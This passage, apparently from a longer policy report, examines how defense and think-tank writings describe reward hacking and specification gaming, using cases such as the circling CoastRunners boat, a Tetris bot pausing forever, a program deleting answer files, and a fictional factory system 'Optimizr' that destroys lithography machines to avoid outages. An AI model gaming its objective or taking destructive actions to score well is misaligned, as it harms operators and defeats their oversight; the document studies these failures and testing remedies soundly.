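The Eurisko sentence also merges two stories. It places the rule that took credit for other rules in a naval strategy game, but Lenat placed that rule in Eurisko's study of its own heuristics. The story about the game was that Eurisko's fleets won a tournament by exploiting the rulebook. A naval officer who read the merged version would picture a system that invented tactics and then corrupted them, which is more alarming than either original story.

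In the last case, "a computer program" deletes the files that hold the correct answers and receives a perfect score. The short version leaves out both the search by the repair tool GenProg and the coding error in the test, so readers aren't told what caused this behavior.

None of the five cases depends on a mistake in simulated physics. Scharre and Horowitz left out Feldt's software for stopping aircraft on a carrier, which was also in the collection and would have been an obvious choice for a military audience. That software got perfect scores because a number overflowed. Their selection therefore favors the proxy explanation more than their wording does.

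### The network defender that unplugs computers

Scharre and Horowitz then give a hypothetical military example of a system that defends a network against malware. The system might lock people out because it learns that they introduce much of the malware. Scharre and Horowitz class this as a negative side effect. The system might instead take a computer offline so that no malware can get in, which they class as reward hacking.

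The two labels are hard to tell apart here. Both actions reduce infections, and both go wrong because the objective doesn't measure whether anyone can use the network.

Invented figures can illustrate how a designer might repair the objective and what could happen next. Suppose the system guards 1,000 computers and loses one point for each malware infection. With good filtering, one computer in 5,000 is infected on a given day. The system then loses an average of 0.2 points a day, but it would lose none if it disconnected every computer.

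An engineer would notice a dead network within minutes, and might then deduct 0.01 points for each computer the system keeps offline for a day. Disconnecting everything now loses 10 points a day, so the system leaves the network running. But it still gains by disconnecting any computer whose daily risk of infection is above 1 percent. That may well include the mail server, which takes in files from strangers all day.

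The engineer can set a higher penalty for the mail server. According to the bug explanation, this is ordinary tuning, and a few rounds will produce a usable system. The proxy explanation implies that the engineer needs to set the right penalty for everything people value about the network, and that the system will settle on outcomes whose penalty is too low. Scharre and Horowitz say only that the designers would not have intended these results.

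### Among the other weaknesses

The passage on reward hacking comes after entries on brittleness (a system failing when its surroundings change), predictability and explainability, and before entries on bias, system accidents and failures between people and machines. Under predictability, Scharre and Horowitz describe Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 when fairly simple algorithms made erroneous trades. Under system accidents, they describe two pricing programs on Amazon that raised the price of a biology textbook to more than $23 million.

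The boat doesn't fit well with the neighboring entries in this list. It circled in the same game it had trained on, so its surroundings hadn't changed, and it wasn't reacting to a rival algorithm. It also outperformed people on the measure it was given. A reader of the list will still probably take reward hacking for one more way that immature software breaks.

Earlier in the primer, Scharre and Horowitz list the conditions under which machine learning can match or beat human performance. The task needs "a clear metric for better performance", a limited range of options, and either training data or a way to simulate it. CoastRunners met all of these conditions. An official who used the list to choose projects would learn where an optimizer is likely to be strong, but not that a strong optimizer is also better at exploiting a badly specified goal, as the CoastRunners agent did.

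In the web version of the primer, the boat's picture appears in the discussion of bias, between a paragraph on unrepresentative training data and one on how hard it is for militaries to simulate real war. The caption accurately says that the system circled the targets to maximize its score. The placement may be an accident of layout, and Scharre and Horowitz define bias broadly enough to include a badly chosen objective. Still, someone who skims the pictures could conclude that the boat had learned from bad data. The agent had generated its own data by playing the real game, and more of the same data would only have made it better at circling.

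### "The machine might cheat"

A day later, C4ISRNET, a trade publication on military information technology, summarized the primer in *4 ways AI can let humans down on the battlefield* (2018). The first of the article's four headings was "The machine might cheat".

The retelling kept only two of the five cases, Tetris and the deleted file. It dropped the boat, the only case whose scoring a reader could follow, and the quotation from Lehman and colleagues, the only part of the primer's passage that contrasted the measure with the desired outcome.

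C4ISRNET also changed the two remaining cases. It wrote that the Tetris bot paused the game to prevent "an undesired outcome", without saying who considered it undesired. It wrote that the other program learned that "rather than taking a test, it was easier to delete" the file of answers. The primer mentions neither the test-taking nor the word "easier" in its sentence about this program, and these additions make the program sound like a student weighing honest work against a shortcut. The version that deleted the files was one of many edited versions, and it survived because it scored well, without having made any such choice.

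"Easier" is partly right, because a search may need fewer lucky edits to delete a file than to repair a program. Lehman and colleagues meant roughly this when they called loopholes simpler for evolution. But the article presents this fact about the search as the program's reason for deleting the file.

Knox and colleagues consider even the term "reward hacking" unfair to the agent. "Cheat" is a stronger accusation, since cheating usually means knowingly breaking a rule. The article says the machines did not play by the rules their designers expected, but nobody had written a rule against pausing. Both the bug explanation and the proxy explanation start from a score that people chose, and the headline draws attention away from that choice.

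People don't usually think of a cheat as confused, so the word makes a reader less likely to think that the machine misunderstood its task. The article's opening weakens this effect by describing AI as "still immature", with systems that learn by failing in spectacular and sometimes hilarious ways. A reader would expect such failures to stop as the technology matures.

### An argument for waiting

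In August 2018 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018), a white paper aimed mainly at the defense community. Google had announced in June, after protests by thousands of its employees, that it would stop work on the US military's drone program when its contract ended. Eckersley pointed out that governments could go ahead without Google, and set out four dangers for them to consider first.

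One danger was that reinforcement learning systems behave unpredictably. Eckersley wrote that they are prone to follow "the mathematically literal interpretation of their objective" to get a higher score, instead of doing what their designers intended. Eckersley's description is closer to the proxy explanation than anything Scharre and Horowitz wrote in their own words, because it includes both the score and the pressure to raise it.

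Eckersley illustrated the point with two videos. The caption to the first says that the boat collects "bonus points" instead of finishing the course. In CoastRunners, the targets were the ordinary source of points. Calling these points a bonus suggests that the main score rewarded racing and that the agent pursued extra points instead.

The second video shows an agent playing Road Runner, an Atari game in which a bird flees a coyote. The agent gets itself killed to stay on Level 1, because it has learned to score more points there than on Level 2. Eckersley calls this "reward misinterpretation".

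The example comes from *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), which gives a different diagnosis. The paper calls the behavior a local optimum, a strategy that beats any small change to it but is not the best available. Level 2 takes a long time to master. Suppose, with invented figures, that replaying Level 1 earns 5,000 points, while on Level 2 a beginner earns 1,000 before dying and an expert earns 8,000. An agent that has learned only Level 1 scores more by dying and replaying it than by going on to Level 2. To score higher still, it would first have to play Level 2 badly for a long time.

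A perfect score maximizer would have learned to play Level 2, so the Road Runner agent was not strictly following its objective. Saunders and colleagues note that the game does give agents a reason to stay alive, but that theirs never became good enough to learn it. Eckersley presents the two videos as examples of the same thing, but they differ in whether greater capability would help. A more skilled Road Runner agent might well move on to Level 2, while a more skilled boat would circle the lagoon more efficiently.

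The experiment behind the second video supports Eckersley's caution better. Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent to learn without ever making a catastrophic mistake, which in Road Runner meant any death on Level 1. For about four and a half hours, a person watched the agent and blocked each fatal move. A neural network then learned to copy the person's decisions and took over. Deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001, but did not stop, because the agent found situations in which the network failed to recognize a fatal move.

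Saunders and colleagues also tried leaving the agent unblocked and penalizing it for fatal moves. They set the penalty 15,000 points above the best total that agents had reached without oversight, so no later gain could make dying worthwhile. Deaths became less common, but the rate did not appear to be falling toward zero. In a similar comparison in Pong, the agent kept forgetting how bad the penalized action was and had to repeat it to relearn. This was a failure of learning and had little to do with a loophole. Saunders and colleagues also estimated that their blocking method would take years of human labor on some other Atari games.

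Eckersley moves from the two videos to the battlefield, which, unlike Go, is not a closed system with settled rules. He concludes that militaries should not deploy reinforcement learning until "significant breakthroughs" make it robust and predictable in a complex and hostile world. But the boat misbehaved inside a closed system with settled rules, so its behavior is not direct evidence of how an agent copes with surprises. It supports his conclusion indirectly, though he doesn't explain how. If researchers overlooked a gap in the scoring of a game they could replay as often as they liked, they will probably overlook gaps in the objective of a weapon they can't test in a real war.

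Scharre and Horowitz recommended a different policy based on much the same evidence. They expected even responsible militaries to use flawed AI systems because the advantages are too great, just as people keep using computers that hackers can break into. In the meantime, they asked for more government investment in safety research. The disagreement is mainly about whether a military can hold off on using such systems, rather than about why the boat circled.

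Eckersley still recommended that militaries use machine learning for logistics, maintenance and defensive cybersecurity. Scharre and Horowitz had set their hypothetical failure in the last of these. Eckersley sorted uses mainly by how much harm a mistake could do. If a defensive system disconnects a mail server, the harm is small because someone can reconnect it.

### Other books and briefings

*Army of None* (2018), Scharre's book on autonomous weapons for general readers, covers two of the same cases at greater length. Scharre used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation" for a result that satisfies a goal in a way the goal's author would reject. He explained that Eurisko's rule H59 reached the top score by listing itself as the originator of other successful rules, and that H59 was the optimal rule under the programmer's framework. This account of the scoring is much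 better than the primer's, but he described the setting as a computer role-playing game, which is no more accurate than the primer's version.

The book also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's mathematical explanation for such results. A system that optimizes a function will often push unconstrained variables "to extreme values". The number of working computers in the invented network is such a variable. When the objective counts only infections, the system can reduce that number to zero without penalty.

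Scharre concluded that probably no set of rules, followed blindly, would avoid harmful outcomes. He described research on machines that learn what people want by observing them, and on machines that people can correct or switch off. He also compared the exploits with a success. DeepMind's program for the Atari game Breakout learned to tunnel through the edge of a wall of bricks and bounce the ball along the top, as good human players do. According to *Army of None*, the program found the tunnel "by exploring the space of possibilities", just as the Tetris bot found the pause button. The comparison isn't exact, because the Tetris software searched ahead during play instead of learning over many games, but it shows that a search for a high score can find tricks people admire as well as ones they reject.

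This is the fullest version of the proxy explanation in any of these texts. It appears in a chapter on superintelligence, near a hypothetical example of an AI that keeps people safe and happy by burying them in lead-lined coffins with heroin drips. Scharre says plainly that the problem doesn't require general intelligence, but a procurement officer might still skip the chapter as speculation.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) prepared *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018) as a briefing for delegates to talks on autonomous weapons in April 2018. UNIDIR thanked Scharre for his input, but the briefing contains none of the stories. It warns in a single sentence that systems with "the wrong goals", or with incorrect or biased data, can learn the wrong behaviors, sometimes in surprising ways. A footnote refers readers to Amodei and colleagues.

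UNIDIR explained machine learning with the example of a machine that optimizes its chances of winning at chess. In *Unpriming the pump*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2018) objected that this example hides the requirement that someone be able to state the goal in a form a computer can calculate. Suchman did not discuss gaming, but a delegate would need to know about this requirement to understand gaming. The rules of chess define winning, so a program can optimize exactly what its designers want. In most other tasks, designers have to choose a substitute for what they want, which the chess example does not show.

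A year later, Scharre no longer listed the gaming of objectives among AI's weaknesses. The section on the limits of AI in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Scharre 2019) discusses brittleness, opacity and deliberate deception by adversaries. The paper comes closest to the topic when it warns that autonomous systems might perform as programmed "but not in ways that human leaders desire". It says this could happen because leaders change their minds in a crisis, as American leaders did in 1962 after the Soviets shot down a reconnaissance plane over Cuba. That problem can arise even if the objective was right when leaders approved it.

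Scharre wrote or contributed to four of these texts, and C4ISRNET summarized one of them. Only Eckersley's paper is a separate retelling, so the similarities among the others are weak evidence of what defense analysts in general believed.

### The four questions, text by text

| Text | Cause | Search for a higher score | Remedy | A more capable system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre and Horowitz | An improperly specified goal | Partly, in a quotation and an earlier account of learning | Testing, human oversight and safety research, none of it specific to gaming | No forecast |
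| C4ISRNET | Poorly defined goals and a machine that cheats | Not mentioned | Proper goals, by implication | Better, by implication, as the technology matures |
| Eckersley | Literal pursuit of a mathematical objective | Mentioned briefly | No military use before breakthroughs; open research on safety | Capability is likely to keep outrunning safety |
| *Army of None* | Any rule followed blindly | Described, with examples | Machines that learn what people want and accept correction | The flaw will recur |
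| UNIDIR | Wrong goals or bad data | Not connected with failure | Checks that behavior is safe | No forecast |

A reader of almost any of these texts could say that somebody had specified the goal badly, so the cause column looks fairly uniform. The texts differ in the other columns. C4ISRNET's readers had good reason to expect the problem to fade, while a reader of *Army of None* would expect it to recur.

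Krakovna and colleagues later predicted that a better algorithm can end up further from what the designer intended. None of the five texts contains this prediction. Eckersley came closest, but he was writing about reliability in general, and his Road Runner example suggests the opposite. The prediction has since become much easier to check. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds that more capable models game their objectives in more sophisticated ways, and CNAS (2026) now treats gaming as one way a system can become misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than the intended objective.

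## Georgetown's briefs of 2021: proxies for policymakers, simulator bugs for engineers

In 2018 Scharre and Horowitz called the objective function the "goal", which left policymakers without a separate term for what the designers wanted. Two 2021 papers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, supplied one. In July, *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner 2021) used twelve fictional disasters to explain how AI systems fail. In December, *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner 2021) discussed specification, the task of conveying to a machine learning system what its designers want it to do.

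Both papers use a scheme that CSET borrowed from safety researchers at DeepMind, which divides failures into three kinds. A robustness failure happens when unusual inputs make a system malfunction. A specification failure, the kind that includes gaming, happens when the system works toward something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. An assurance failure happens when people can't adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

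### Three levels and a mug

Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification. The ideal specification describes what the designer wants. The design specification is the proxy objective that the designer builds into the system. The revealed specification is what the system does in the real world.

In their example, the ideal specification is that a robot moves a mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. For the design specification, the designer might write a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place.

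They don't write the formula out, but an invented version shows how the levels can come apart:

score = −(seconds taken) − 10 × (meters from mug to target) − 5 × (seconds spent too close to other objects)

A robot that gently sets the mug on its target after 8 seconds scores −8, while one that drops the mug from just above the target finishes in 6 seconds and scores −6, but cracks the mug. Training will favor dropping the mug because it scores higher. The invented formula includes everything in Rudner and Toner's design specification and, like theirs, omits the requirement that the mug stay intact.

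A robot can also misbehave when its formula is correct. If the target was always beside the sink in training, the robot might learn to carry mugs to the sink, and keep doing so when someone wants one on the table. The formula already penalizes this, so rewriting it won't help, though more varied training might. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses "specification gaming" only for a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and "goal misgeneralization" for a gap between the design objective and the behavior. Rudner and Toner write only that the revealed specification typically differs from both the ideal and design specifications. Readers can tell from this that the fault may lie in the formula or in what the robot learned, but Rudner and Toner don't explain that the two faults need different fixes.

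### Why designers end up with a proxy

Rudner and Toner trace the problem to how people build these systems. Most learning algorithms need an objective in mathematical form, and designers manage to write down "only a simplified proxy" for their real aim. Good proxies are harder to find for complicated tasks. Rudner and Toner state this proxy explanation more directly than any of the 2018 texts do, and it doesn't require anyone to have been careless.

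Some proxies are good enough. Designers of an image classifier want a program that labels any image correctly, but they can only instruct it to make as few mistakes as possible on a particular set of labeled images. This usually works well. Rudner and Toner observe that many of the tasks on which machine learning had progressed most had proxies like this one. An official who judges the technology by its successes is therefore judging from a favorable sample of tasks.

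They illustrate the problem with a captive dolphin in Mississippi, whose handler wanted a clean pool and gave it a fish for each piece of trash it brought. Once the dolphin learned this, it began to store trash in a corner of its habitat and tear off small pieces to trade for fish. Tearing a sheet of paper into ten pieces would earn it ten fish instead of one, and most of the paper would stay in the water in the meantime.

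The dolphin example suits readers who suspect that gaming is a software problem, because it involves no software. It is less helpful for explaining how a machine comes to behave this way because, unlike a dolphin working for fish, a program in training doesn't want a high score. Rudner and Toner describe training as a gradual tweaking of numbers a page before the dolphin, but they don't connect the two.

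Their sentence about the boat is accurate. Arnold and Toner, in half a sentence, describe the boat as "learning to set itself on fire to earn points", but the fires were incidental. A reader of the shorter version would reasonably conclude that the game had a rule rewarding fires and that the rule should be removed.

Rudner and Toner suggest remedies from research on better ways to convey what people want. OpenAI's proposals for the boat included two of these methods, imitating people and learning from their judgments. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip after people compared hundreds of pairs of video clips. The same 2017 research produced the robot arm that only appeared to grasp, an example that Arnold and Toner mention but Rudner and Toner don't. In a third approach, inverse reward design, the system treats its written objective as one piece of evidence about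 what people want. A mug robot built this way might slow down or ask for help when it meets an object that its designer never considered. Rudner and Toner say that none of these methods guarantees success and that many are too costly or difficult to use widely.

Rudner and Toner also expect the problem to grow, because more advanced systems will take on more complex tasks, where good proxies are scarcer. Krakovna and colleagues expect it to grow because systems will get better at searching for solutions. A ministry that keeps machine learning in narrow, tightly prescribed settings, as Rudner and Toner advise, has dealt with the danger if it comes only from harder tasks. But if it also comes from stronger search, a system that behaved well for years could begin to game its objective after an upgrade, even with the same task.

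### What engineers should catch and what leaders should watch

Rudner and Toner explain gaming with boats and simulated robots, but they tell policymakers not to worry much about such cases. The simplest specification problems, such as a simulated robot that exploits a bug to do something physically impossible, usually become obvious well before deployment. Catching them is a job for engineers and is "less relevant for high-level decision-makers". They say leaders should worry about misspecifications that stay hidden in tests and appear only over a long time or at large scale.

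The main example is social media, which Scharre and Horowitz had also mentioned. Companies such as Facebook and YouTube trained systems to recommend whatever kept users engaged, and for some users that appears to include disinformation and extremist content. The other example is an Amazon tool that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. Amazon trained it on the résumés of people the company had already hired, and the tool learned to mark down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

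There is a good case for dividing the work this way, because it gives each group the faults it has the power to fix. Senior officials have little time, and most of them couldn't usefully inspect a physics simulator. Anyone who watches a simulated walker hook its legs together and slide along the ground can see that something is wrong, nobody gets hurt, and an engineer can repair the simulator without asking permission. But even an engineer who sees early that a recommender is causing harm can't replace engagement as its objective, because engagement is also the company's source of revenue and changing the objective is a business decision.

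By contrast, Krakovna and colleagues had argued a year earlier that simulator exploits only seem irrelevant to the real world. The underlying problem, they wrote, is "a failure of abstraction", meaning that the designer assumed something false about the world the system would act in. They imagined a traffic management system whose designers might assume, probably without noticing, that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. A sufficiently capable system could find and exploit one in the city's equipment, where simulator engineers would never see it.

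In an endnote, Rudner and Toner limit "specification" to the objective function. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), following Krakovna and colleagues, uses the word for everything the designer provides, including the training environment. A faulty simulator is a specification mistake under this broader definition, but under the narrow one it is hard to say why Rudner and Toner list robots that exploit simulator bugs as specification gaming, since the objective may have been fine.

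Simulator exploits can also be hard to spot. Those in the famous collections are obvious, partly because researchers remember and retell the absurd ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a program learns to plan supply convoys in a simulator where refueling is instantaneous, when it really takes half an hour. With small trucks that stop four times for fuel, the trip takes 10 hours in the simulator and 12 on the road. With large trucks that never stop, it takes 11 hours in both. The program chooses the small trucks, which appear to save an hour but actually add one. The exploit is easy to miss because no truck does anything impossible and the buyer was hoping to save time.

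Leaders also decide how much testing engineers can do to catch these failures. Arnold and Toner list competitive pressure as a cause of accidents because it tempts companies, militaries and governments to cut corners on testing. They ask Congress to pay for a national testbed where developers could stress-test AI systems. An official who has read that simulator exploits are mostly a concern for engineers has less reason to support the testbed. The engineers' tools are also limited. CSET opened the *Key Concepts* series by pointing out that engineers can validate an aircraft to an extremely low chance of failure but have no comparable guarantee for machine learning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists scalable methods for discovering specification loopholes among the things researchers need to work out.

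The examples that Rudner and Toner assign to leaders don't support the division very well either. Amazon's own engineers found the fault in the résumé tool after several months of work on it, and it is unclear how much Amazon ever used the tool. The fault also involved little of the search for loopholes that distinguishes gaming, because the tool copied a pattern in the hiring decisions it had learned from. The recommenders are a stronger example. According to Arnold and Toner, the platforms had to keep adding emergency updates and patches, and Rudner and Toner note that it was unclear whether changes to the engagement metrics had solved the problem. The proxy explanation predicts repeated patching with no clear end, although the companies' interest in keeping people on the site could account for much of it.

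A fairer reading is that Rudner and Toner meant to separate failures that show up quickly from failures that show up late, and picked simulator bugs as an example of the quick kind. That distinction is sound, but it is different from the one between software errors and poor objectives. The boat's objective was poor and anyone could see the result within minutes, while the convoy planner exploits a software error that might go unnoticed until the trucks are on the road. CSET gave leaders a larger role in a later brief on how AI failures could escalate a military crisis. It recommended involving senior decision-makers "as much as possible" in developing, testing and evaluating the systems they will rely on.

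Rudner and Toner give policymakers two questions to ask about any proposed system: what objective its designers have specified, and what perverse behavior optimizing that objective could encourage. These are good questions for the boat, the dolphin and the recommender, but they would have helped little with Feldt's aircraft brakes. Stopping the plane with little stress on it was a sensible objective, and thinking about it would not have revealed that very large forces rolled over to zero in the simulator. A third question, about what the designers have assumed about the simulator or the equipment, would have been more likely to expose the problem.

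### What testing can be expected to find

Arnold and Toner are less confident than Rudner and Toner that gaming will show up early. They hope that developers will catch most reward hacking in testing and fix it before anyone relies on the system, but they warn that even the most rigorous testing "cannot possibly anticipate all of the ways" in which AI systems might misinterpret instructions. They add that even the rarest malfunctions are bound to occur as the systems spread and are used in more varied conditions.

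The warning is partly arithmetic. Suppose a failure happens once in 100,000 runs. A developer who tests a system 10,000 times has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. If customers then run the system a million times a day, the failure will happen about ten times a day.

That calculation suits a fault like a loose wire better than it suits gaming. A system that has found a loophole tends to exploit it whenever it can, as the boat did, rather than once in 100,000 runs. A few tests may therefore be enough to reveal a loophole that exists in the test environment, but even a million simulator tests won't reveal one that exists only in the real plant or city. The reassurance from testing therefore depends less on the number of runs than on how closely the test environment matches the real one, including its defects.

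"Misinterpret" is misleading here too, because it suggests that the system misunderstood and that a cleverer one would have understood. In the scenario that follows, the software does exactly what the managers told it to.

### The chip factory

The scenario concerns ChipCorp, a fictional maker of computer chips. Its old software took precise commands, such as speeding up a particular conveyor belt when a backlog formed. Its new software, Optimizr, uses reinforcement learning and takes high-level goals. It uses the plant's schematics and sensor data to run thousands of simulations a minute. It then picks the best way to reach the goal and sends commands straight to the equipment.

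Soon after ChipCorp switches Optimizr on, it sends an unusual series of commands to the six lithography machines, which print the circuits and cost over $100 million each. The commands trigger a previously unknown mechanical flaw. The machines overheat and melt down within minutes, and ChipCorp goes bankrupt. Investigators find that managers had told Optimizr to minimize unplanned outages on the packaging line that quarter. With no lithography machines there are no chips to package, so the packaging line never starts and can't have an outage.

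If the line normally has three unplanned outages a quarter, then ordinary operation scores −3 and a ruined factory scores 0. A manager could have found this loophole on paper by asking how a factory might have no outages at all. Rewarding the number of chips packaged would close it. The word "unplanned" leaves a second loophole, since the software could schedule every stoppage in advance as maintenance.

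The objective explains why Optimizr would keep the packaging line idle, but not why it would cause a meltdown. Switching the lithography machines off would have produced the same score, and Arnold and Toner don't explain why Optimizr wouldn't do that instead. One possible reason is that people can restart a machine that is merely off, and the line might then run and break down before the quarter ends.

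Whether Optimizr gamed its objective depends on whether the simulation it used to choose its actions contained the flaw. If the simulation contained it, perhaps because the flaw followed from the schematics in a way no engineer had noticed, Optimizr could have found that certain commands destroy the machines and that destroying them produces a perfect score, then gamed the objective by sending those commands. If the simulation didn't contain it, Optimizr couldn't have predicted the meltdown. It would have sent the commands for some other purpose to machines that turned out to be fragile, and the investigators' explanation would be plausible but wrong. Arnold and Toner hedge on this point, writing that the system "apparently" reasoned this way and putting "reasoned" in quotation marks.

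Investigators at a real ChipCorp could find out whether Optimizr gamed its objective or caused the meltdown by accident by checking whether the simulation logs predicted overheating before it sent the commands. If Optimizr was gaming its objective, it would look for another way to keep the line idle after the lithography machines were fixed. If the meltdown was an accident, fixing the machines might be enough, although the objective would still be a bad one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that investigators need to trace a failure to specification, learning, execution or some interaction of these, instead of automatically blaming the objective.

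Arnold and Toner call their scenarios fictional but plausible, and say that most draw on real incidents. An endnote names two inspirations for the chip factory. One is the paper about the software that paused Tetris, which, like the factory's system, avoided a bad outcome by making sure that nothing happened. The other is a cyberattack that damaged a German steel mill. The scenario combines the software's strategy with the kind of damage that human attackers caused at the mill. It shows how gaming could destroy a factory, but neither incident is evidence that gaming has damaged one.

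The Optimizr example counts against the division of labor that Toner and Rudner proposed five months later. If Optimizr was gaming its objective, the undiscovered flaw in the lithography machines was, like the overflow in Feldt's simulator, a technical fault that an optimizer could turn into a high score. By the later paper's standard, such a fault would be a matter for engineers, but this one didn't show up until the first day of production, and it bankrupted the company.

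### The military scenarios

Arnold and Toner wrote for policymakers in general, and two of their twelve scenarios are military. Both illustrate robustness.

| Type of failure | Civilian scenarios | Military scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Skin-cancer app, driverless taxis, power utility, chemical plant | Missile defense, targeting |
| Specification | Power utility, navigation apps, chip factory | None |
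| Assurance | Oil or chemical tanker, ambulance routing, airliner autopilot | None |

In the missile-defense scenario, an American system mistakes an unusual glare over the Bering Strait for a series of missile launches and fires interceptors. Chinese commanders believe they are under attack and retaliate. In the targeting scenario, insurgents steal the code of an Air Force image-recognition system, work out which painted patterns it classifies as enemy vehicles, and paint those patterns on school buses. American strikes then kill 140 children. Both systems fail because they misinterpret their sensor data, not because anyone gave them a bad objective.

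The specification scenarios are civilian. In one, a utility's software responds to high electricity prices during a heat wave by running the turbines until they wear out, because its objective doesn't include wear. In another, navigation apps send drivers down roads that are empty because of a wildfire. Arnold and Toner treat these as cases where the objective left something out, and present only the chip factory as reward hacking.

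A defense reader could easily conclude that military AI fails in strange weather or against a clever enemy, and that badly chosen objectives are a problem for companies seeking profit or clicks. That reader would ask for more varied training data and better protection against deception, which are worth having but would not show what behavior a system's score rewards.

A missile defense system could also have a specification failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that designers deduct 1,000,000 points for missing a real missile and 1 point for firing at nothing. The system should then fire whenever the chance of a real launch is above about one in a million. It might judge a glare correctly and put the chance of a launch at one in 10,000. It would still fire, because it would lose 100 points on average by holding fire and only about 1 by firing. The outcome is the same as in Arnold and Toner's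 scenario, but here the sensors and the software that interprets them have worked perfectly, so training the system on more pictures of glare might not help.

The state of the research may explain why the military examples ended up under robustness. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) sorted about 15,000 papers and found that robustness was the clearest and most cohesive area. Much of it dealt with inputs that an attacker designs to fool a system, a subject that is easy to explain to military readers. They chose reward learning for its bearing on specification, but it seemed "a more awkward fit" with AI safety, and much of the work in it had other motives, such as making robots more responsive to their users.

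The gap persisted when Rudner and Toner wrote for commanders directly, with Probasco and Burtell. Their paper, *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco et al., 2024), offers a framework for judging software that helps officers make decisions, covering the system's scope, its data and its interaction with people. It cites three other primers from the *Key Concepts* series but not the one on specification. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) keeps the same three headings.

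The omission is partly reasonable, because many of these tools identify vehicles or summarize reports and an officer decides what to do next, which leaves less for an optimizer to exploit. But Probasco and colleagues also list software that generates and compares courses of action, and mention a NATO team studying how reinforcement learning could support military decisions. A program trained with reinforcement learning needs a score for each plan, such as ground gained or losses avoided, and an officer who works through the three headings could approve the program without asking what the score measures.

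## The case that engineering and testing remove the problem

In an American defense program, an officer who approves a planning program without asking what its score measures is usually relying on a test engineer to ask. In 2019 CNA, a research organization advising the US Navy on AI safety, described rigorous requirements, testing and legal review of weapons as standard practice at the Department of Defense. Engineers who favor the bug explanation can base a strong case on that practice.

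People who make this case don't have to claim that anyone can write a perfect objective. They can accept that training needs a proxy and that an optimizer will exploit it, and still expect tests to catch the bad behavior before it does harm. A reward for finishing the race may come too rarely for the boat to learn from it, but checking whether the boat finished is still a good test, because a test doesn't have to teach it anything. The hidden second score in Leike and colleagues' grid version of the race served as a test of this kind.

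The engineers plan to write better requirements, validate the simulator, test in stages, limit what the system may do, and monitor it once it is in service.

### Requirements and simulators

A requirement for CoastRunners might be that the boat completes the course within three minutes in at least 95 of 100 races. A boat that circled in the lagoon would complete none. Whoever wrote the requirement wouldn't need to know that the lagoon existed or why circling in it scored so many points.

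Few military tasks have a goal as clear as crossing a finish line. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists poor requirements among the difficulties of testing autonomous systems. It describes these requirements as often "too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable, or poorly defined".

The requirement for Robert Feldt's aircraft-braking software was sound, but the simulator recorded very large forces as zero stress, so better requirements would not have helped.

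Metamorphic testing could have exposed this error. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), testers can use it when they don't know the correct output but do know how the output should change if they change the input. Few people could say exactly how much stress a landing bomber should undergo, but braking harder shouldn't eliminate it. A tester who raised the braking force step by step would have seen the recorded stress climb and then drop to zero.

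The creatures that Karl Sims evolved, which shot through the water by twitching, would fail a similar check. Their extra energy came from time steps that were too long for such fast motion. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the energy of the part that swings five times a second grew more than 5,000-fold in one second. With steps of a thousandth, it would grow only about 2.5-fold. A creature that really swims should go about as fast with either step length, so one that slows to a crawl with shorter steps was getting its speed from the error.

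Both checks take little effort, but a tester has to know where to look. The department accredits test data for a particular intended use. If it accredits simulators the same way, the people validating them will concentrate on the conditions they expect to matter. Feldt's simulator could have been accurate for every force that a sensible braking program would apply, and the winning programs would still have applied forces for which it was wrong.

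The Department of Defense recommends adversarial testing, which uses each result to choose the next test and so searches for failures much as training searches for points. But the available tools are all designed for testers who already have an accredited simulated environment. A tool that took its readings from Feldt's simulator would also record zero stress and report no failure. To find the overflow, testers would have to search for faults in the simulator itself and check its readings against another source.

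### Stages, limits and monitoring

An exploit that passes these checks still has to work outside the simulator. A real arresting cable has no memory to overflow, so the winning programs' enormous forces would have caused visible damage on the first trial. Engineers test in stages so that such damage happens to inexpensive equipment, perhaps a weighted sled in place of an aircraft.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested AI pilots for air combat in stages. After simulated fights, the software flew the X-62A VISTA, a modified fighter jet, against a real F-16. Edwards Air Force Base reported that the flights began with defensive maneuvers. The aircraft flew nose to nose only later, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The team had fail-safes in place, and Breaking Defense (2024), citing a DARPA video, reported that the VISTA never violated human norms for safe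 flight.

Josh Wallin, an analyst at CNAS, describes a less smooth move from the simulator to a real aircraft with a safety pilot aboard. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he recalls that many of the novel behaviors that had excited people in simulation "were reasons that the test pilots would shut off the autonomy". Both accounts can be true if the pilots intervened early enough, or if the developers changed the software afterwards.

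This is encouraging for the engineers' case because people who knew the job stopped behavior that had looked good in simulation. But Wallin did not say that the behavior exploited errors in the simulator, and some of it may have been sound tactics that alarmed an experienced pilot. A tester who switches off everything unfamiliar would stop the circling boat, but would also reject useful strategies like the tunnel that DeepMind's program dug in Breakout.

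Staging would not have helped with the boat. The boat trained in the actual game, so there was no later, more realistic stage where circling would stop earning points. To find the problem, someone had to watch it race or count how often it finished.

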